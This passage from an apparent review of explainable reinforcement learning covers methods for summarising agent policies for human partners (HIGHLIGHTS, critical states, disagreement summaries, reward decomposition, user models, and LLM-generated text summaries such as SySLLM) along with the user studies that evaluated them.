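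All of these participants judged agents from the outside. None of them had to work with one.

### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar method for people who supervise a robot. A critical state is one in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal, and the paper defines it in two ways.

One definition of a critical state uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a threshold, meaning that the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works only for agents that act nearly at random when the choice is unimportant. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero entropy everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore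 trained their agents with an extra reward for randomness.

Under the other definition, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than t. At the edge of the collapsed floor, the average is (40 + 38 − 60) / 3 = 6, so the difference is 34. In the corridor, the difference is 1. Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable in practice.

They recorded 10,000 steps of driving and kept the most critical 10%. To avoid repetition, they sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each.

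People are meant to learn from the situations that are missing as well as from those they see. Suppose a car's critical states include people on a crosswalk but nobody crossing elsewhere. A passenger who notices this omission will be ready to take control when someone steps into the road away from a crosswalk.

A study with 72 people suggests that viewers easily overlook missing critical states. It used the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The researchers built sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and told a comparison group only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw the policy take a wrong action trusted it much less. People whose set lacked a critical state rated the policy about as highly as those who saw a correct set, and showed only a weak tendency to take control more often. If an agent fails to recognise a kind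 of danger, it is probably safer to tell the viewer than to hope they notice a missing clip.

In the main study, 60 people learned about two driving policies, one better trained than the other, by seeing each policy's critical states, its behaviour in random states, or a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Most of the trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

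The same people were also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy, even though the worse one could not handle some of the test situations. So the summary helped people distinguish the two policies but also made them more willing to leave the worse one in control. Since nobody drove, the study doesn't show which effect would matter more on the road.

### Situations in which two agents disagree

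Two good agents may rate the same states as important and act identically in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will then look alike, even if the agents differ everywhere else. Amitai and Amir (2022) solve this in *I Don't Think So* by running the agents together.

One agent, the leader, controls the simulation. In every state, the algorithm looks up what the other agent would do. When the two actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulation then returns to the point of disagreement and the leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the world the simulation reaches.

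This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right. The algorithm ranks them by how much the resulting final states differ in value. It puts both agents' Q-values on a common scale, adds the two agents' valuations of each final state, and takes the difference between the totals. A disagreement ranks high if both agents assign a high value to one final state and a low value to the other. The five resulting clips show both agents on screen at once, and a further rule limits how much the clips may overlap.

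In one experiment, 74 people compared three agents that play Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points and the others 50,000 and 55,000. In all three comparisons, people who saw disagreement summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Many HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent looked indecisive, apparently because one clip showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

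The other experiment's results were less clear. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary for agents driving on a highway, and said which agent had more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with disagreement summaries for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did somewhat worse with disagreement summaries on a question about another pair, but not significantly. They had no clear preference.

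A collaborator usually has just one agent to understand, but this method could still help her when that agent is updated. An operator who knows last year's robot mainly needs to learn what the new version does differently, and running the two versions together would find the situations where they differ. Nobody in these experiments used the summaries that way.

### Adding reasons to the clips

A clip shows what an agent does but not why, so researchers have tried adding local explanations to the selected states. The results depend a good deal on the kind of explanation.

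Huber and colleagues added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. The maps did not significantly improve participants' ability to choose the better agent or identify the objects that mattered to it. Participants' written descriptions of the agents' strategies showed a trend towards improvement when the maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant." Huber and colleagues suggest that the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. Viewers also had to work out how the agent's attention to something like a ghost affects a plan that takes many steps.

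Reward decomposition gave better results. It splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards and shows them as bars. For the rescue robot, one bar might stand for victims found, another for time and a third for the risk of collapse. Designers have to build this in from the start, because the agent learns a separate Q-function for each kind of reward and adds them up to choose an action.

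*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* tested the bars with 127 people on highway driving and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred speed or the right-hand lane. The bars significantly improved their answers in both settings. Combining the bars with HIGHLIGHTS was no better overall than combining them with frequent states, though it seemed to help when two priorities were close. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS states with bars judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw frequent states with bars and 26% for those who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips.

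The test favoured the bars because it asked about priorities, which the bars show almost directly. The people who got bars also saw still images instead of video. A partner who wants to know when the robot will turn round, or how long it will take, would learn less from such a display.

### A fork where a partner is waiting

All these measures of importance depend on what is at stake for the agent, which can be quite different from what is at stake for its partner. This is clear from the formulas alone.

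Suppose the robot comes to a fork in a corridor, where going left has a Q-value of 40 and going right has a Q-value of 37. A medic with a stretcher is waiting in one branch and will have to back out if the robot enters it. The robot's reward does not include her time. The table compares the fork with the collapse edge and the open corridor. The last column uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which the Pac-Man study of reward decomposition used because several moves in that version of the game were redundant.

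| Situation | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse edge | 40, 38, −60 | 100 | 34 | 2 |
| Open corridor | 40, 39, 38 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork with a partner waiting | 40, 37 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The HIGHLIGHTS measure gives the fork an importance of 3 and the collapse edge 100. If the runs include five well-separated places like the collapse edge, those can fill a five-clip summary, leaving no room for the fork. The robot loses little by taking the wrong branch, but the medic needs to know which one it will take.

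Ranking the situations by what is at stake for her would reverse the order. Suppose she meets such a fork twice a mission, guesses wrong half the time, and loses five minutes with each wrong guess. Knowing which way the robot turns would save her an average of five minutes a mission. If she keeps off damaged floors whatever the robot does, knowing how it behaves at the collapse edge would not help her.

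HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might keep the fork because it looks different from a collapse. But another fork with a dead end on one side would have a higher importance and could replace it, even if nobody were waiting there. The fork comes first in the last column of the table only by chance. If the branches were worth 40 and 39.5, it would fall to last place, though the medic would need the information just as much. A disagreement summary would rank the fork low too, since either branch leaves the robot about equally well off.

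Training the robot on the team's result would solve part of the problem. If the medic's lost minutes reduced the robot's reward, the Q-value of her branch would fall and the importance of the fork would rise. But some choices matter only because both partners have to make the same one. When two people meet in a corridor, keeping left works as well as keeping right, as long as both do the same. If a robot trained with partners who always adapted to it, both sides could have the same Q-value, and the importance of the choice would be zero, even though a new partner would still need to know which side the robot takes.

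Some published methods take account of the person or of coordination. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) selects clips for someone who must decide when to take over, but its scores measure how well the clips convey the agent's policy and Q-values, not what the person stands to lose. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chooses demonstrations to fit what the user already believes, but it had not yet been tested on people.

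*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* is about coordination within a team of agents. It compared its new summaries with a baseline that showed each agent's likely tasks in separate charts, side by side, which made it harder to see how the agents' tasks depended on each other. Participants still rated the new summaries only slightly higher, possibly because the baseline's flowchart-like layout was familiar. A person who joins such a team would also need to see how the agents coordinate with her.

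Amir and colleagues propose another way to choose situations without relying on the agent's Q-values. They suggest asking people to program their own agents for the task and looking at which situations those people chose to distinguish. If some of them were medics, their programs might well include a rule about forks where someone is waiting.

A designer can also do this by hand, starting from the list of decisions the collaborator has to make. She could search the runs for moments when one of those decisions comes up, reserve two of the five clips for them, and let HIGHLIGHTS-DIV choose the other three. The simulation has to include a partner, because otherwise the recordings will never show the robot at a fork where someone is waiting.

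## Matching the summary to how people generalise

The five clips, however well chosen, won't show every fork the medic will meet. She has to infer what the robot will do at the others, and another viewer might infer something different from the same clips. The most informative selection therefore depends on how the viewer reasons.

Researchers model this reasoning as either copying or inferring goals. A viewer who copies looks for the most similar situation in the summary and expects the same action. The machine-learning version is *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to map situations directly to actions without representing a goal. A viewer who infers goals works out what the agent values, then predicts the action that would serve those values in the new situation. The machine-learning version is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward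 function that would explain it.

### Two readings of a detour

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a delivery robot that moves on a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each move and another 3 for crossing a muddy square. Suppose a clip shows one muddy square directly between the robot and its destination. The robot turns left and goes round the mud. This takes two extra moves, so it loses one point fewer than it would by crossing.

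In a new place, a muddy square is again straight ahead, but the destination is now one column further to the right. A viewer who copies expects the robot to turn left, as it did last time. A viewer who infers goals thinks the robot is trying to avoid both mud and extra moves, so she correctly expects it to turn right, which avoids both.

But one clip does not tell her what the robot will do at a strip of mud that is one square deep but so wide that going round takes four extra moves. The clip showed only that mud is at least as bad for the robot as two extra moves. If mud is worse than four, the robot will go round, and otherwise it will walk through. A second clip, in which the robot walks through such a strip, would show her that mud is no worse than four extra moves.

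The second clip may lead the viewer who copies to conclude that the robot goes round narrow mud and through wide mud. She would then wrongly expect it to go round a narrow patch next to a wall, where going round takes six extra moves.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes this uncertainty in general terms. An observer can rule out an action in a new environment only if some other action would be better under every internal model the agent could have that fits the observations. Even careful reasoning may leave several possible actions.

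### Choosing clips for each kind of viewer

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the selection problem so that it includes the viewer. Let π* be the agent's policy, T a summary of k state-action pairs, and M a model of how the viewer generalises. The viewer reconstructs a policy π̂(T, M) from the summary. The designer looks for the T that maximises

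ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Importance-based methods such as HIGHLIGHTS have no M in them.

Lage and colleagues model a copying viewer with a program that links situations in a network by similarity and spreads the actions shown in the summary to the other situations. The selection algorithm adds one example at a time, choosing whichever leaves the fewest wrong predictions for situations outside the summary.

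For a goal-inferring viewer, the algorithm treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as moves and muddy squares. Each clip limits what the weights can be, because the agent's route must score at least as well as the alternatives. The first mud clip shows that mud is at least as bad as two moves, and the second shows that it is no worse than four. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of clips that limits the weights as much as the agent's whole policy does. It then fills any remaining places in the summary at random.

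Another clip of the robot making a two-move detour, in different surroundings, adds nothing for a viewer who infers the robot's goal, but a viewer who generalises by copying may need it if she will work in surroundings like those.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) refines the choice of clips for viewers who infer the agent's goals by comparing the agent's route with the one the viewer probably expects. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud may expect it to go round the wide strip too, so a good clip to show next is the one where it walks through the strip.

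### When the summary suits the wrong viewer

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a summary doesn't match the way its viewer generalises, starting with simulated viewers. They used a simple Pac-Man game, a simulator of HIV treatment and a grid of coloured squares. In the HIV task, the agent sees six blood measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs. In the grid, each colour carries a reward or a penalty.

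The table shows how often the simulated viewers correctly predicted the agent's action in situations outside the summary. It covers the four summaries that the researchers later showed to people because the effect of a mismatch was clear in them.

| Task | Summary made for | Copying program | Goal-inferring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Goal inference | 76% | 91% |
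| Coloured grid | Copying | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Goal inference | 24% | 91% |

Averages over 75 runs mostly followed the same pattern. The main exception was Pac-Man, where the goal-inferring program did about as well with either summary. When each program had its matching summary, the copying program was more accurate for HIV treatment and Pac-Man. The goal-inferring program was more accurate on the grid, where the copying program lacked important information about the layout.

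Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people one of the four summaries. Each participant predicted the agent's action in nine new situations, with the summary still on screen, and explained how they had decided. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that medical knowledge would not help.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a goal. People who saw the copying summary got 45% of the actions right, compared with 33% for those who saw the goal-inference summary and the 25% expected from guessing.

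On the grid, 27% of people described inferring goals and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. The two summaries worked about equally well, with scores of 38% and 37%, compared with 20% for guessing. Scores differed more by how people reasoned, with 66% for those who described inferring goals and 27% for those who described copying. These groups contained only 20 and 11 people, and nobody assigned them to a method, so the goal-inferring group may simply have understood the task better.

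The study shows that the same person may reason differently about different agents. Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy the agent when a task is unfamiliar. Planning on an agent's behalf is also hard without knowing what its actions lead to, and few people could have worked out how a disguised drug affects six disguised measurements.

Even with the better summary, people got more than half of the HIV actions wrong. The simulated viewers did much better on the same questions, partly because people paid attention to different things. Some compared the shapes of the bar charts showing the blood tests. On the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only colour mattered. A designer can choose perfect examples for a viewer who copies what the agent did in similar situations, and still fail if the actual viewer has a different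 idea of which situations are similar.

### Summaries that work for either viewer

A designer who does not know how the viewer will reason could look for a summary that works either way. In a short companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for such summaries in the same three tasks, using only simulated viewers.

Some summaries worked well for both copying and goal-inference programs in the Pac-Man and HIV treatment tasks. In the HIV task, summaries made for goal-inference programs also worked fairly well for copying programs when the clips were two or three steps long, and better than when they were four steps long. This may be because, with the total number of steps fixed, shorter clips leave room for more starting points. In the grid task, no summary worked well for both kinds of program. In all three tasks, each program still did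 best with a summary made for it.

It is best to find out how the viewer reasons. When nothing is known about that, a sensible compromise is to test each candidate summary on both simulated viewers and keep the one with the better worst score. For HIV treatment, the scores in the first table favour the goal-inference summary, whose worst score is 76%, over the copying summary, whose worst is 44%. Yet real people did better with the copying summary, because most of them copied. The nine questions also exaggerated the difference, since the copying program got only 33% of them right from the goal-inference summary, compared with 76% overall.

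### Examples that reveal a robot's objectives

Before this work, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, designed summaries for people who infer goals. Their simulated self-driving car weighed its distance from another car against speed, smoothness and reaching its lane. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, so their algorithm looked for situations where the two would behave differently, such as a merge in which the car must either cut in front of another car or brake and go behind it.

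A perfect reasoner could identify the right set of objectives from one example, because every set produces a slightly different best route. People cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of an imprecise viewer, who keeps a possible set of objectives in mind as long as its best route is close enough to the one she saw. The models differed in how they defined "close" and in whether the viewer discarded unlikely sets or only gave them less weight.

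The 161 participants saw the resulting examples, then picked the car's route from four options in each of six new situations. The score combined accuracy with confidence. One model assumed that people discard an objective when its route looks physically different from the one on screen, and it produced significantly better scores than the perfect-reasoner model. Most of the other models improved scores little, even though they showed more examples, and the number of examples had no relation to the scores.

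People also made a mistake that the models had not predicted. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then made the algorithm include an example of each manoeuvre. Only this combined version did better than a random selection of eight examples, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

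This result suggests that people partly copy even when they are trying to work out what a car values. Designers should therefore show both behaviours if an agent switches between two. A clip of the robot avoiding a cracked corridor should come with one of it entering a corridor where the risk is lower. The first clip alone could leave the operator worse informed than no clip would.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption that viewers infer the agent's goals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) still makes it, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some support for it. In Narayan's study, 25 people explained their predictions about two robots on grids. Fifteen mostly talked about costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. The fifteen also predicted the robots' routes better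 than most of the others. But the examples came from a curriculum designed for learners who infer goals, and the tasks resembled Lage and colleagues' grid much more than their HIV task.

### Generalising about language models

People who use language models generalise from a few examples too, often relying on what they know about other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it. When they did, a program could learn to predict the changes, and a wrong answer tended to have more influence than a right one.

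Vafa and colleagues used that program to estimate how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It ranked last if they required 99% confidence, because its correct answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. The differences between models at 99% were small, and all eight are now obsolete. The result still matters for summaries because a more capable agent can be harder to predict from a few successes.

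Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI systems too. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5's success had no relation to how hard humans found them, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They lowered their expectations most after it failed an easy problem and raised them most after it solved a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

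How an agent is presented can strengthen this habit. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people made 60 choices between a human and an AI system and saw the result of each. The AI was better only at problems that humans find hard. When it had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it the easy problems as well, compared with 15% when it appeared as a "black box".

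People also project their own preferences onto AI systems. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. More generous participants expected the model to be more generous, and people with more experience of AI predicted no better.

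These participants saw none of GPT-4o's choices before predicting them, so the study measures what people assume without a summary. Newer models may behave more as people expect on average, but people who assume a model shares their preferences could still be wrong, because two people with opposite preferences can't both be right about the same model. A summary should include cases where the agent does something its user would not do, since she is unlikely to think of them herself.

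None of these experiments involved an agent carrying out a long task, but they suggest that, besides copying and inferring goals, viewers of a summary ask what a person, often themselves, would do.

### Asking for predictions and correcting the summary

Since designers can't know which method a viewer will use, they should show her a short summary and ask what the agent will do in situations the summary leaves out. The best questions are about situations where the methods lead to different predictions. If she says the delivery robot will turn left when its destination is to the right, she is copying, and needs either more varied clips or a plain statement of the robot's goal. If she says it will go round the wide strip of mud, she overestimates how strongly the robot avoids mud, and needs the clip in which it walks through.

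Lee and colleagues automated this process. Their program keeps a large set of guesses about what the viewer believes and updates it after each clip and each answer. When she makes a mistake, it shows her the correct route and a simple clip about the point she missed, then asks another question. If she gets that wrong too, it keeps correcting her and asking questions until she answers correctly.

They tested it with 206 people on two tasks, the delivery robot and a harder one with a skateboard that the robot could ride. One group saw only clips, a second also answered questions and saw corrections, and a third received the full programme. The groups had the same median number of clips and questions combined. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in new places, and the researchers measured how many points each predicted route would lose compared with the real one. The full programme reduced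 this loss by 43% compared with clips alone, mostly on the harder task. The second group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

Participants' ratings of their understanding did not differ between the groups, so asking viewers whether they understand would not have revealed the benefit. On the harder task, people who received corrections without further clips found the teaching less usable than those who only watched. Some of them asked for more demonstrations, so a designer who tests viewers should have extra clips ready.

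A fixed summary can't adapt to each viewer, but a designer can improve it by testing it on a few people first. Viewers tend to make the same mistakes. Narayan reviewed earlier participants' wrong answers and found that on many questions, most of the errors were the same wrong route. On others, different wrong routes came from the same false belief, such as that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two moves. If 40% of viewers share a false belief and a question reliably reveals it, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five testers will show it. The designer can then replace a clip that didn't teach the testers anything with one that corrects the mistake, and try the new version on five other people.

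## Putting the summary into words

Viewers can draw different conclusions from the same clips, so a designer may do better to write the conclusion down. For the delivery robot, one sentence is enough: the robot goes around mud if the detour takes two extra moves, and through it if the detour takes four or more. Readers then don't have to work out the penalty for mud from two clips.

However, a written summary can describe something the agent never does, whereas even an unrepresentative clip shows something it really did. If a sentence about a certain kind of situation is false, it will mislead the reader in every situation of that kind, and she can't tell from the text that it is wrong. Clips also convey things that are hard to describe, such as how much room a robot needs to turn round.

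Until recently, designers who wanted a written summary had to write it themselves or fill in templates. A language model can now write one from recordings of the agent.

### From recorded runs to text

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present a system called SySLLM that does this. It doesn't need the agent's Q-values, only a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. It works in six steps:

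1. Run the agent for a number of episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at the task.
2. Translate every observation and action into words. For the rescue robot, an observation might become "thick smoke ahead, open door on the left", and the action "turn left". In the experiments, hand-written rules produced these captions.
3. Store the captions in order, with the reward so far and the number of the episode. Admoni and colleagues call this record the textual experience buffer.
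4. Put the buffer into a structured prompt for the language model, along with general instructions, a description of the task and its rules, and a specification of the output.
5. If the buffer is too long for the model, divide it into parts, have the model summarise each part, and then have it summarise the summaries. Fifty rescue missions of 200 steps each, at 50 words a step, would come to half a million words.
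6. Generate several candidate summaries and choose a representative one.

SySLLM makes the final choice using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It averages the candidates' embeddings, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and takes one from the middle of the ranking. In an earlier paper on the method, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), the system took the fifth closest of ten candidates. The researchers wanted a compromise between candidates near the average, which tend to be general, and those far from it, which contain more detail about particular situations.

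The prompt took several attempts to write. The first version asked only for a description of the agent's behaviour and produced generic text. The final version asks for recurring patterns, responses to obstacles, differences between episodes, and an estimate of how far the agent can see.

This process can lose information. The captions may leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour, such as the battery level. A rare problem may not occur in any of the recorded runs, or it may be lost when the model condenses several partial summaries into one. The final choice doesn't catch errors either, because it compares the candidates only with each other. If most of them contain the same false claim, the representative one probably will too.

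### How well the text matched experts' descriptions

Admoni and colleagues used SySLLM on nine policies. Seven were for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Three of these had to find a key and unlock a door. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only a 3 × 3 area, and one acted at random. The other four had to avoid moving obstacles, get past lava, open a red door and a blue door, or find a way through walls. The last two were for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One collected resources and the other acted at random.

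Graduate students who had experience training agents then described eight of the nine policies. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and each wrote a summary, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims and compared them, giving 1 point for a full match, half a point for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in SySLLM's summary. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the expert supports, including claims the expert hadn't thought of but accepted after reading them.

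| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Door, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Door, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Walls | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Three of the recall figures and two of the precision figures are below 0.8, although Admoni and colleagues describe the scores as consistently above it. At the average precision, a summary with twelve claims loses about two points, which could mean two false claims or four partly right ones. All the experts rejected a claim that the agent in the world with walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

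These scores measure agreement with experts who had seen two minutes of behaviour. An expert might accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, or reject a true one because the video didn't include an example. The experts also noticed different things. The summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

Comparing a summary with the recorded data can reveal other problems. The sample summary of the goal-directed agent in the 2025 paper refers to "70 episodes", although the system had recorded 50. The model may have taken the number from the prompt, which gave a limit of 70 steps per episode. The summary correctly reports that successful episodes usually take 15 to 25 steps, but it omits how often the agent fails (7% of 500 test episodes) and what happens when it does.

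### What readers preferred and what they could do

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM's text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied moments when a lot is at stake for the agent. The 192 participants watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then saw both summaries and rated each for clarity, usefulness and six other qualities. The text scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the text.

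Next, participants had to pick out the agent that matched a summary from three 20-second videos. They did this once for each of the three door-unlocking agents, with some participants getting only text and others only clips. Both groups did better than chance, and they didn't differ significantly on any agent. Neither group did better on all three agents, with odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39. Admoni and colleagues describe this as performing equally well or better with text, but the figures show only that there was no clear difference. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched clips, but not significantly more accurate.

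The study shows that people like the text and can use it to tell an agent apart from two very different ones. It did not measure whether they could predict the agent's next action, and none of them worked with an agent.

People don't always prefer text. In *Why?* (2021), all ten participants preferred a tool's visual explanations to a baseline's wordy text, and one gave up on the text because it "made no sense".

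### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Some participants in the SySLLM study liked the text because it gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning apparently random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had no access to the agent's reasons, so it came up with one that seemed to fit, using a record of observations, actions and rewards and a description of the task.

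An experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. In a simulated rescue mission, an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain single actions that fit both strategies.

When the prompt contained examples of the agent's states and actions, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 60% of the time for agents that rescued first and never for agents that explored first. With no information about the agent's behaviour, the figures were 70% and 0%. Its answers apparently reflected an assumption that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people as soon as possible. When the prompt contained the relevant branch of a decision tree, a simple model of the policy that the researchers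 had fitted to the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time for both strategies.

These were explanations of single actions by a model that is now old, and each figure comes from only 20 cases. But SySLLM's prompt also combines a description of the task with a record of states and actions. Most of the agents in its tests did what their task required, so a language model could have guessed much of their behaviour from the task description. The random agents are better evidence that SySLLM used the record, because it correctly described them as having no coherent strategy. A designer can test whether a summary draws on the record by asking for a second summary without it. Claims in both versions may be guesses and are worth checking first.

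Readers can't be relied on to find the errors. In the same paper, 29 university students marked statements they thought were false, but their marks had no significant relation to which statements were actually false. The odds of predicting the agent's next action correctly were about four times as high with explanations from the decision tree as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations from examples of states and actions. This suggests that the explanations from examples made people's predictions worse than they would have been with no explanation. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent.

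### Describing a team of agents

A summary of several agents must also convey how they work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this by finding the team's most probable plan. They reduce each situation to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and count how often each situation leads to each of the others. The most probable plan is the path from start to finish whose steps have the highest product of probabilities. They find it by giving each step a length of −log p, where p is the step's probability, and computing the shortest path. Finally, they keep only the moments when robots complete a task and chart them, with one row for each robot.

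In one example, a flying robot and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The full model contains 63 situations and 577 possible transitions, but the chart has only three columns. First the flying robot and one ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and finally the flying robot fights the fire.

Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people, who also saw animations of the most probable plan. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Both formats showed the same kind of plan, so this study isolates the effect of format better than the SySLLM study, where the text and the clips contained different information. But the test favoured the chart, because some questions were about which robots a task required, which the chart shows directly.

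Even the most probable plan may be uncommon. If a plan has seven steps and each has a probability of 90%, the team follows the whole plan only 48% of the time.

The problem is harder when each agent acts on its own observations and there is no shared clock. It is tempting to summarise each agent separately and put the results side by side, but this can be seriously misleading. Suppose two rescue robots divide up a building with three wings, and never start in the same one:

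| Robot A starts in | Robot B starts in | Share of missions |
|---|---|---|
| North | East | 20% |
| North | South | 20% |
| East | North | 20% |
| South | North | 20% |
| East | South | 10% |
| South | East | 10% |

Robots A and B each start in the north wing in 40% of missions and in each of the other two wings in 30%. Separate summaries would give "north wing first" as the most likely behaviour of both robots, although they never start there together. A medic who read these summaries might go to the east wing expecting to have it to herself, but a robot starts there in 60% of missions. The percentages for each robot are correct, but they leave out how one robot's choice depends on the other's.

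*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* avoids this by recording the whole team's tasks in one diagram for each episode. Each task appears once, with the names of the agents that completed it, and arrows show the order of each agent's tasks. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, the diagram leaves their order open. For the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes, participants saw the diagram's contents as a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules. They answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the baseline of separate charts.

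The paper also uses this information to answer questions in words, distinguishing what *must* happen from what *may*. An answer might be that task A must be complete before two agents can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete.

A larger team's plans can vary too much for any one of them to represent the rest. With nine agents and seven tasks, the 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan occurred more than once. In that case, a designer can write down what the plans have in common. For the two robots, she could write, "The robots never start in the same wing. In four missions out of five, one of them starts in the north." This is true of all the plans in the table, and it would stop the medic from expecting both robots in the north wing.

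### Writing a sentence that someone can use

A true statement can be useless because it would fit almost any competent agent. For example, SySLLM's summary of the agent that avoids moving obstacles includes the claim that it "makes informed navigation decisions". Its summary of the agent with two doors is more useful because it specifies that the agent opens the red door before the blue one.

A useful sentence usually needs a condition, an action and any important exception. Take the supply robot that goes south with a heavy load and north with a light one. Suppose that a new version also goes north whenever its battery light is red, because the charger is there. A weak summary sentence would be:

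> The robot adapts its route intelligently to its load and battery level.

This is accurate and easy to read, and people might well rate it highly. But the medic still doesn't know which corridor to take. A better sentence would be:

> With a heavy load, the robot takes the south corridor, unless its battery light is red, in which case it goes north.

The condition is a heavy load, the action is taking the south corridor, and the exception is a red light. She can see both the load and the light before she leaves the depot.

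### Checking each sentence against recorded runs

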